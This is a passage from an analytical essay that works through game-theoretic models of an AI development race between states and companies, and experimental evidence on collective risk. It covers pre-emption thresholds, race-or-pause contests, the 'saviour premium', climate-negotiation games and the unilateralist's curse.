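| Planner's | (c + 2ph)/(1 − p) | 202 | 2,002 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the break-even and planner's thresholds about tenfold but leaves the pre-emption threshold at 2. Tan calls the range between the pre-emption and break-even thresholds the "suicide region". If h is 100 and the prize is 20, the leader gets 10 − 50 − 1 = −41 and the follower gets −50. Each would rather lead than follow, so they race to deploy an AI that leaves both much worse off than if neither had deployed.

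A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises the top but not the bottom. (Tan's formula for the width has the wrong sign, but his conclusion is right.) Safety research narrows the region. If it lowers p to 0.1 and h is 100, the region runs from 1.1 to 12.2 instead of from 2 to 102.

The size of the harm cancels completely, but its probability, p, still matters a little, because a leader whose AI causes a catastrophe doesn't collect the prize. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the pre-emption threshold rises from 2 to 10. This qualifies Tan's prediction that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, will fail to slow the race. In his model, actors are not deterred by learning that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but they are somewhat deterred by learning that it is more likely, though even a rise to 0.9 wouldn't stop a race for a prize of 20.

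Tan considers his result consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China accelerated AI development while experts warned of extinction. But we would see the same thing if the people in charge thought the risk was small.

### A contest that a pausing state can win

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two states chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. The risk of losing control is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state does.

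The contest has the same form as in Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness of 1/σ, where σ measures uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses gains an extra lead of 0.15. If the states are otherwise level and σ is 0.1, the racing state wins 82 percent of the time.

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the states always wins, so σ represents luck, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

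A safe win is worth 1, and h is measured in multiples of it. If the winner takes all, a state gets 0 when its rival wins safely. For two equally capable states, A's payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.1226h |
| A races | 0.695 − 0.1226h | 0.425 − 0.15h |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too once h is above about 1.6, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium from that point. If B races, A does better by pausing only if h is above about 8.9, which makes pausing dominant above that value. Between the two values the game is a Stag Hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust".

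The harm doesn't cancel in the right-hand column because A can still win after pausing. When both states race, the total risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. When A pauses and B races, A wins 18 percent of the time with a safe AI, which lowers the total to about 12.3 percent. If h is large enough, even this reduction of 2.7 percentage points is worth more to A than the higher chance of winning from racing.

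With less luck in the contest, the pausing state wins less often, and the case for pausing alone collapses. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these values for equally capable states:

| σ | Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | Mutual pausing is stable if h is above | Pausing beats racing against a racer if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 2.3 | never |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.2 | 53 |
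| 0.1 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, a state that pauses while its rival races is certain to lose, as the follower is in Tan's model. The harm also cancels. If its rival races, A gets −0.15h by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15h by racing, so it races at any h. But mutual pausing is stable once h is above 2.3.

A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing easier. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0 and σ is 0.1, mutual pausing is stable above about 0.8, and pausing is the better response to a racer above about 5.9.

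When one state has a clear lead, trust can matter less. Suppose the front-runner is 0.2 ahead, with σ again at 0.1. If h is above about 1.4, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard joins it only if h is above about 3.6, because racing against a paused front-runner would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other.

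Even when both states agree to a moratorium in this model, one of them still builds a superintelligence, which is perfectly safe, so mutual pausing is worth 0.5 to each state. If a moratorium meant that nobody ever built a superintelligence, and each state valued this no more than coming second, A would stick to it only if h were above 5.7.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. These surveys support the claim that the danger is significant, but not the assumption that a pause would remove all of it.

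Roussel and colleagues also argue that states may be moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, because people increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be very harmful. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This evidence shows concern, but the model depends on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good it thinks winning would be. A government could sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still value winning too highly to pause. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that the current situation is still mostly competitive.

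### What A's restraint changes

In the follower's payoff, Tan assumes that if A waits, B immediately deploys an AI exactly as dangerous as A's would have been. A therefore faces the same expected harm whether or not it deploys.

Tan compares the AI race with nuclear deterrence to show how unusual he thinks the race is. In his version of a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first survives, so waiting is worth 0 and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the numbers used above, the threshold for striking would be 102 if h is 100 and 1,002 if h is 1,000. These are the break-even values, because the formula is the same. Harm deters only in the nuclear case because Tan assumes that waiting lets a state avoid a nuclear war but not an AI catastrophe.

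Intermediate cases are possible. Neither paper makes the calculation that follows, but it changes only this one assumption. Let q be the probability that B deploys if A waits, and suppose that both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting then gives A −qph. Deploying still gives it (1 − p)b − ph − c. The two are equal when

b = [c + (1 − q)ph]/(1 − p).

With c at 1 and p at 0.5, the pre-emption threshold becomes:

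| q | h = 100 | h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 502 |
| 0 | 102 | 1,002 |

The harm cancels only in the top row, where B is certain to deploy. If there is a 10 percent chance that B will hold back, making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the threshold from 12 to 102. The shared harm deters A in proportion to 1 − q, the chance that A's restraint prevents the deployment.

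When the prize is 20 and the harm from the catastrophe, h, is 100, deploying gives A −41 and waiting gives it −50q. A therefore waits if q is below 0.82, which means there is more than an 18 percent chance that B will hold back. When h is 1,000, A waits if q is below 0.982, so the chance that B will hold back only has to be more than 1.8 percent.

B faces the same choice, so q isn't fixed. If each actor is sure the other will deploy, both try to deploy first, but if each is sure the other will wait, both wait and get 0. The suicide region is therefore a Stag Hunt, as long as each actor believes the other could hold back. Tan is right that no amount of shared harm removes the equilibrium in which both race, but a larger harm reduces the trust needed for the one in which both wait.

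### Models that include a rival's restraint

Abraham and colleagues have both cases in a single table. In their model, both countries suffer the same expected harm if either accelerates. Suppose that the first prize is 12 and the second prize is 2. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 20 percent chance of finishing first. Its payoffs for two levels of expected harm are:

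| Outcome | Expected harm of 1 | Expected harm of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 9 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 2 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | −1 |

If its rival accelerates, the country gains 3 by accelerating too (6 instead of 3, or 2 instead of −1), because the expected harm is the same either way, as in Tan's model. If its rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises the country's expected prize by 3 but brings expected harm it could have avoided. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when the expected harm exceeds 3.

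A country that isn't sure its rival will keep to the normal pace needs a larger expected harm before it does so itself. It should keep to the normal pace if the expected harm, multiplied by the chance that its rival does the same, is more than 3. If the expected harm is 5, it must be more than 60 percent confident that its rival will keep to that pace, but if the expected harm is 30, anything above 10 percent is enough.

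*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with payoffs that are easier to interpret. The winner of the race gains b if its AI is safe, the loser loses the same amount, and both lose h if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. Nothing changes if neither side builds. Against a rival that holds back, building gives a state (1 − p)b − ph, so mutual restraint is stable if

p > b/(b + h).

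If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, p only has to exceed 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of attempts to stop AI progress. He argues that states can possess nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A state that holds back therefore can't retaliate if its rival succeeds, so he thinks deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post answers that this figure would be right only if the harm from a catastrophe were no greater than the benefit of winning.

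The 10 percent figure, however, assumes complete trust in the rival. With less trust, p has to be higher, though usually not by much:

| Chance that the rival holds back | Restraint is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |

These figures again assume that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Ash's figure is about right for a state that thinks its rival has only a 10 percent chance of holding back. He also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce, so the two sides may disagree more about trust than about payoffs.

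According to the post, the 10 percent condition doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. That is true if a state is certain its rival will hold back, because it then has no fear of losing. If the state is less certain, how bad losing is does matter. For example, if losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a state that was 80 percent confident its rival would hold back would do the same only if p were above 14 percent, instead of 12.

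Katzke and Futerman take the fear of losing the race much more seriously. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about their own survival. A state would then consider domination by a rival as bad as extinction. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. China would then either lose control of the superintelligence or use it to dominate the United States. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds a superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

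Making the catastrophe worse would not change this choice, because domination is defined as equally bad. The United States would hold back only if it could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent. In Tan's model, by contrast, the follower gets 0 if the leader's AI is safe, even though he describes this outcome as a loss of sovereignty. If he assigned the follower a loss instead, the pre-emption threshold would be even lower.

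Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer mutual restraint to any kind of race. They argue that if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of racing claim, a race to build it also carries a high risk of a great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of whoever controls the AI taking over their own country.

Some of these dangers fall only on a state that builds, so they don't cancel even when its rival is certain to race. A rival has less reason to bomb a state's data centres if the state has no project to stop. A coup by the people who control a national superintelligence can happen only if the nation has one. In the example with an h of 100, an extra expected loss of 10 to the leader would raise Tan's pre-emption threshold from 2 to 22, even with q at 1. But it isn't clear that the losses are this large, and advocates of racing could reply that a state with no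 project may be more vulnerable to attack later.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state should cooperate if the chance that its rival will do so is above some threshold, which falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable relative to a race. They don't state the threshold, but it can be calculated from their illustrative payoffs. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state and mutual defection 1. If only one state defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make cooperation better whatever the rival does and contradict the text.) A state then does better by cooperating if its rival has more than an 11 percent chance of cooperating. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50 percent.

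Mutual restraint is harder to achieve in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* by Root (2026), who works at RAND, as do Abraham and colleagues. The paper begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

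### A race already under way

Tan has a reply to at least some of these models. He says Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, when each country can still choose whether to cooperate. His own game starts once the race is under way and assumes by default that the opponent is accelerating, which means setting q to 1 in the formula above.

This explains the difference between the two papers, but it doesn't show that q is 1 in the real world. A race in progress is good evidence that a rival will probably continue. It is weaker evidence about what the rival would do if it saw the other side stop, because the rival may be racing only out of fear of losing.

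The number of rivals is a better argument for a high q. Tan notes that the harm still cancels with more than two actors. Extra actors also make the conditions for cancellation more realistic. If A has five rivals, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of deploying when A waits, the chance that at least one deploys is 97 percent. If c is 1, p is 0.5 and h is 100, A's threshold falls from 52 with one such rival to about 5 with five. An agreement that covered all five could therefore restrain A far more than a promise from one, which would have little effect.

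Even a rival that is certain to deploy may not deploy immediately. In Tan's model, the longer an actor works on safety before it deploys, the smaller the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that this chance is 0.5 now and halves every five years, and that B will deploy one year from now if A waits. B's AI will then have a p of about 0.435. By waiting, A lowers its expected harm by 6.5 if h is 100 and by 65 if h is 1,000. The pre-emption threshold rises from 2 to about 15 in the first case and to about 131 in the second. The harm cancels completely only if waiting changes neither the chance that the rival deploys nor the danger of the AI it deploys. (Tan also considers actors who believe that a rival's AI would be more dangerous than their own, which gives them another reason to deploy first.)

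Tan describes one situation in which the cancellation effect disappears. If an actor can verify that its rival will remain technically unable to deploy AGI for a long time, q is 0, at least for a while, so the actor can ignore the threat of pre-emption and deploy only above the break-even threshold. Tan expects this stability to end as the technology matures, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy might release an unsafe system first in self-defence. He therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

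The LessWrong post quotes a similar objection to arms control from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that a state could too easily break out of an agreement and race to superintelligence, and would be too tempted to do so when the advantage is decisive.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that they threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case because a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which other states could see without inspections, and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less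 computing power.

The repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model also suggests that restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In each round, two countries choose a pace, and AGI arrives with a fixed probability. Until it arrives, they earn money from ordinary AI. If either accelerates, both accelerate in every later round, so a country that cheats loses the future earnings from cooperation.

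The example with an expected harm of 1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the countries play only once. Suppose that in each round before AGI arrives, each country earns 2 if both keep to the normal pace and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 3. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping to the agreement is worth 25 and cheating is worth 17.1, so the threat of losing future cooperation is enough to deter cheating. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping to the agreement is worth 9 and cheating is worth 9.5, because too few rounds remain, on average, for the threat to work.

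Root finds that repeated play makes competition worse, so repetition alone doesn't guarantee restraint. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the threat works only if each country can detect that the other has sped up. The more the countries earn from ordinary AI when both keep to the normal pace rather than both accelerating, the stronger the threat is.

A larger shared harm can deter cheating even when the future is shorter. In the example with a 50 percent chance of AGI in each round, raising the expected harm from 1 to 2 lowers the value of cheating from 9.5 to 8.5, while keeping to the agreement is still worth 9. The harm deters cheating here because a country that keeps to the agreement avoids it, provided its rival does too.

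## What people do in experiments when the whole group bears the loss

The models so far assume that actors choose the option with the highest expected payoff. On that assumption, a shared loss deters nobody in Tan's model, while in others it deters actors who expect their rivals to hold back. Real people may behave differently, and researchers have tested this with games, played for money, in which the group shares the loss. Most of these games imitate climate negotiations, so players pay to prevent a disaster rather than race to build something dangerous.

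### Paying to prevent a disaster

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had thirty groups of six students try to raise €120 for a common fund. Each student started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached the target, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

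A fair share of the target is €20 each. The stakes at each level of risk, and the results, were:

| Risk if the target is missed | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures in the bottom row are unsurprising, because those groups did better by keeping their money and taking the risk. In the middle row, paying had no advantage even if everyone else paid. Only the 90 percent groups had a good reason to meet the target, and half of them narrowly missed it. Each student had an incentive to pay a little less and hope the others would make up the difference.

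### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Students in the 2008 experiment knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know the exact amount. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, put them in groups of ten, and gave them instructions that didn't mention the climate.

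Each player had €11 in working capital and could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip contributed by anyone in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before choosing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

With a known threshold, this is a coordination game with two equilibria, like the Stag Hunt. If the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth ends up with €12.50 by doing the same and €2.75 by giving nothing. If nobody else gives anything, the tenth can't prevent the loss alone and does best by giving nothing too.

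In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had contributed. Each chip within that range lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment. An expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. Buying all 200 chips would therefore have been best for the group, but a self-interested player would have bought none.

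The experiment also varied whether players knew the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. Each row covers ten groups:

| Threshold | Loss | Average pledge | Average contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 |
| Known | Uncertain | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 |
| Uncertain | Known | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 |

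When players didn't know the threshold, they pledged slightly more but gave about half as much. Sixteen of those 20 groups contributed too little to reduce the chance of disaster, and the other four lowered it only to between 80 and 93 percent. Players still gave more than the theory predicts. Fewer than a third gave nothing, and many gave exactly their ten cheap chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had almost no effect, but the range of possible losses was narrow. Even a loss of €10 was large enough to make meeting a known threshold worthwhile for a player who expected the others to pay. An AI catastrophe might be anything from an expensive accident to extinction, and the experiment didn't test a range that wide.

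The uncertain threshold seems closer to the AI case, because nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it becomes dangerous, and because in most of the models above, an actor's restraint makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't guarantee safety. An agreement to stop at a particular capability level would work like the known threshold only if the parties believed that the danger began there. Two racing states should be somewhat easier to restrain than a group of ten, however, because each would receive half of the benefit of its restraint instead of a tenth.

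Groups can cooperate even when the threshold is somewhat uncertain. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide, and their results strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the dividing line is a range about 16 chips wide. In a range that narrow, one chip lowers the chance of the loss by about 6 percentage points, which makes it worth its price to the person who buys it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, experiments also show that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

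### Promises and unequal players

The pledges in the 2012 experiment support the earlier distinction between the Stag Hunt, where a promise can be enough to secure cooperation, and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it usually isn't. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged. When they knew the loss but not the threshold, 82 percent gave less than they had pledged.

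Barrett and Dannenberg think communication explains why their known-threshold groups did better than those of Milinski and colleagues. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. In particular, missing the target always cost money in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, while in Milinski and colleagues' 2008 experiment even the groups facing the highest risk had a 10 percent chance of avoiding the loss.

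Talking also helped in other experiments. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about players' feelings and expectations led to better outcomes. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but cooperative players became more willing to keep cooperating after the group had fallen behind. *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* describes groups that faced a 50 percent chance of losing everything if they missed their target. Groups were less likely to succeed when players started with unequal wealth, and much more likely to succeed when players could announce their intended contributions.

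Unequal exposure to the loss can harm cooperation more than unequal wealth alone. When experimenters gave poorer players a greater risk as well as less money, cooperation collapsed because the rich, who were less at risk, contributed proportionally less. This fits the earlier example in which the state with less to lose from a catastrophe builds and the more exposed state holds back.

### A chance of a loss for both

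In the climate games, disaster comes from a group's failure to pay enough. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) uses a two-player game that is much closer to the AI models. Either player can cause a loss to both, and their risks combine by the at-least-one rule.

The 520 participants, mostly undergraduates, played in pairs, changing partners every ten rounds. In each round, a player could pay 12 talers (an experimental currency worth ten US cents each) to be certain of not causing a loss. Paying corresponds to holding back in the AI models, and the 12 talers correspond to the benefit b that an actor gives up.

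In one version, the losses were certain. If one player didn't pay, both lost 10, and if neither paid, both lost 16. Not paying was always better for the individual, but two players who paid lost 12 each while two who didn't lost 16, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other versions, a player who didn't pay had a probability p of causing a larger loss to both:

| Version | Loss to each | Chance if one doesn't pay | Chance if neither pays | Decisions to pay |
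|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10 or 16 | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| p = 0.6 | 19 | 60% | 84% | 41% |
| p = 0.4 | 25 | 40% | 64% | 31% |
| p = 0.2 | 50 | 20% | 36% | 26% |

Players paid little more than half as often at p = 0.4 as in the certain version, even though the expected losses were the same. People who treated a 40 percent chance of losing 25 as equivalent to losing 10 would have had no reason to behave differently. This is discouraging for AI, where the danger is a chance of a very large loss.

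It is less clear that cooperation keeps falling as the loss becomes rarer and larger. The difference in cooperation between loss probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 wasn't statistically significant. The increase at 0.6 was significant, but the expected losses don't quite match there. A player who didn't pay while the partner did gained only 0.6 talers on average, compared with 2 at the lower probabilities, which may explain some of the increase. Kunreuther and colleagues left probabilities below 10 percent with very high losses for future research.

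Players seem to have cooperated less in the chance versions partly because they responded to luck. Among those who didn't pay, a loss raised the odds of paying in the next round by 67 percent if the partner had paid and by 48 percent if the partner hadn't. These players already knew the exact probabilities, so they learned nothing about the risk from a loss. Real developers might therefore respond to a warning shot more than Tan predicts.

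The same habit is less helpful when nothing goes wrong, because players who skipped the payment and escaped a loss were more likely to skip it again. Developers facing a catastrophe that can happen only once would have only escapes to learn from before it happened.

Pairs who saw each other's choices after every round paid slightly less often than pairs who saw only the losses, 31 percent of the time compared with 35. Kunreuther and colleagues had expected them to cooperate more. Knowing what a rival has done isn't enough to produce restraint if each side still gains by defecting.

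### Small stakes and anonymous players

At the end of each session, Kunreuther and colleagues chose one pair at random and paid it for one set of ten rounds. The chosen players earned $25.55 on average from the game. The temptation not to pay when a partner did was at most 2 talers, or 20 cents, so a player lost little money by being kind or careless. A government deciding whether to give up a military advantage faces a much stronger temptation, but it also has far more to lose from a catastrophe. The experiments don't show which of these differences would matter more.

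Most participants were students who didn't know their partners' identities. States know their rivals, deal with them for decades and can punish them in ways that these games don't allow. They also act through officials who may themselves bear little of the harm from a mistake.

In most of the climate games, no player can cause the disaster alone if the others contribute enough to make up the shortfall, but the others may not know they need to. In 2012, two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one player gave much less than promised. Only those two of the 200 players in these groups did this.

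The climate games also have no prize for finishing first, and a free rider doesn't gain power over anyone. The threat of a shared loss may therefore produce more restraint in these games than it would in an AI race.

### AI races in the laboratory

Brief searches found no experiment in which people or language models play an AI race with a shared disaster, although one may exist. The closest recent experiments include the race, but each player bears their own risk.

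In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people to play the race described earlier, in which unsafe development is faster but can lead to a setback. A setback wiped out a player's own earnings, and only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer one. For a player who was unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

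The rules in *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reproduces this race, include a prize of 100 and small payments in each round. For players who are either always safe or always unsafe, a race of average length gives these expected payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

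The first row is Deadlock, while the other two are Stag Hunts. In both the 60 and 90 percent treatments, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. This may help explain why Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the two treatments, a comparison they had planned in advance. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

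Participants were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who started unsafe tended to be unsafe later. There is weaker evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims. When both players had just been safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was significant only in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. All of these results come from exploratory analyses, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

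If a disaster hit both players, staying safe against an unsafe rival would be even less worthwhile. At the highest risk, the safe player's payoff would fall from 5 to about 0.5, because the rival's setback would usually wipe it out. Two safe players would still get 59 each, so the game would remain a Stag Hunt.

*Humans Are More Diverse* has seven language-model systems play the same race, in groups of two to five. Some recalled the rules well but failed to track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Their choices could change when the arithmetic was done for them, or when only the labels for their answers were changed. Systems with similar overall rates of unsafe choices also responded differently to their opponents. Until such systems pass basic tests of understanding the game, their choices are poor evidence of how governments or companies would behave.

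## When actors disagree about whose AI is dangerous

The players in these experiments knew the exact chance of a loss, but nobody knows the chance that a particular AI will cause a catastrophe, so states and companies have to act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues similarly argue that a state responds to the harm it thinks losing control would cause, whether or not it is right. Rivals can also disagree about p, and each may think its own AI is the safer one.

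### Two estimates for every AI

The 2018 essay on coordination between the United States and China allows for such disagreement by labelling each probability with the state that holds it. In its last example, state A thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, while state B puts that chance at 60 percent. Both states give B's AI a 30 percent chance of being harmful.

With the essay's payoffs, a state that comes to see its rival's AI as more dangerous wants an agreement more but is no more likely to build. In the Deadlock example, mutual defection is worth 4.9 to each state and the regime is worth 3.125. Suppose each state comes to believe that its rival's p is 0.6 instead of 0.3, but keeps the same estimate for its own AI. Mutual defection is then worth 2.8 to each, less than the regime, so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma and both states want a binding agreement.

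Suspicion has this effect because the rival's AI adds to the danger whatever the state does. But in Tan's model only one actor deploys, so an actor can prevent its rival from deploying by going first, and suspicion speeds up the race.

### The saviour premium

Let p_A be A's estimate of the danger from its own AI and p_B its estimate of the danger from B's. As in Tan's basic model, B deploys if A waits, the leader pays c and collects b if its AI is safe, and a catastrophe costs each actor h. A's expected payoffs are:

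- Leading: (1 − p_A)b − p_A·h − c
- Following: −p_B·h

Subtracting the second from the first gives A's gain from leading instead of following:

(1 − p_A)b − c + (p_B − p_A)h.

If A thinks the two AIs are equally dangerous, the last term is zero and the harm cancels. If A thinks its own AI is safer, the last term is positive. Tan calls it the *saviour premium*. It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the believed safety gap, and it lowers the prize at which A is willing to deploy to

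b = [c − (p_B − p_A)h]/(1 − p_A).

Suppose that c is 1 and that A puts the danger at 10 percent for its own AI and 20 percent for B's:

| Harm (h) | Saviour premium | A deploys if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −10 |

Without the premium, the threshold would be 1.11 in every row. A negative threshold means that A deploys even if the prize is worthless. If h is 100 and b is 0, A expects −11 from deploying and −20 from waiting. A would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give it 0, but that isn't an option in the model.

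A larger catastrophe therefore makes an actor hurry if it thinks its rival's AI is more dangerous. The actors that fear a catastrophe most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to go first. An actor that thinks its own AI is more dangerous has less reason to hurry as the catastrophe gets larger. For example, if A swaps its two estimates and h is 100, its threshold rises to 13.75.

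Two actors can each act on the belief that their own AI is the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. Suppose their AIs are equally dangerous, with a p of 0.2 if deployed now and 0.1 if deployed in five years. Each actor judges its own AI correctly but thinks the other's is twice as dangerous as it is. A then believes that deploying now (0.2) is no riskier than letting B deploy in five years (also 0.2, in A's view), when deploying now actually doubles the risk. B reasons the same way, so each can rush to deploy in the belief that it is protecting the world from the other's AI.

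Tan thinks that the leaders of AI companies already reason like this. He says Dario Amodei wants Anthropic at the frontier so that it can influence the industry's safety standards. His other examples are Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who he says has called American-led AGI the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. These statements are weaker evidence than Tan suggests. Altman's argument is about who would control a working AI, which affects how bad it would be to lose the race but not the probability of an accident. All three men also run companies that profit from building AI, so their public statements may not reflect their beliefs.

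Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. If he is right, p does differ between developers, and the safest might be justified in acting on a saviour premium. But any developer can make this argument, and we can't use it to identify the safest one.

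In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

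### The unilateralist's curse

Actors who want the same thing and have no bias can also do damage when any one of them can act alone, because the outcome then depends on the most optimistic actor, who is the most likely to be mistaken. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose any one of five actors could take a step that would harm everyone, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With twenty actors, it is 88 percent.

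Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages actors from going ahead alone, and describe three ways to apply it. The actors could pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each could correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting. If this cut each actor's chance of error from 10 to 2 percent, the chance that someone took the harmful step would fall from 41 to about 10 percent. The third way is for each actor to defer to the group or to an authority, even if it still thought the group was wrong.

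An actor has strong reason to correct its own judgement if the others' judgements really are independent. Suppose the step is as likely to be safe as harmful, and each of five actors judges correctly 90 percent of the time. If A judges it safe and then learns that the other four judged it harmful, the odds that A is right are 1 to 729.

Deferring to the group works well or badly depending on how many actors have to agree. This table keeps the five actors and the 10 percent chance of error, and also covers steps that are in fact safe:

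| Who has to judge the step safe | A harmful step goes ahead | A safe step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

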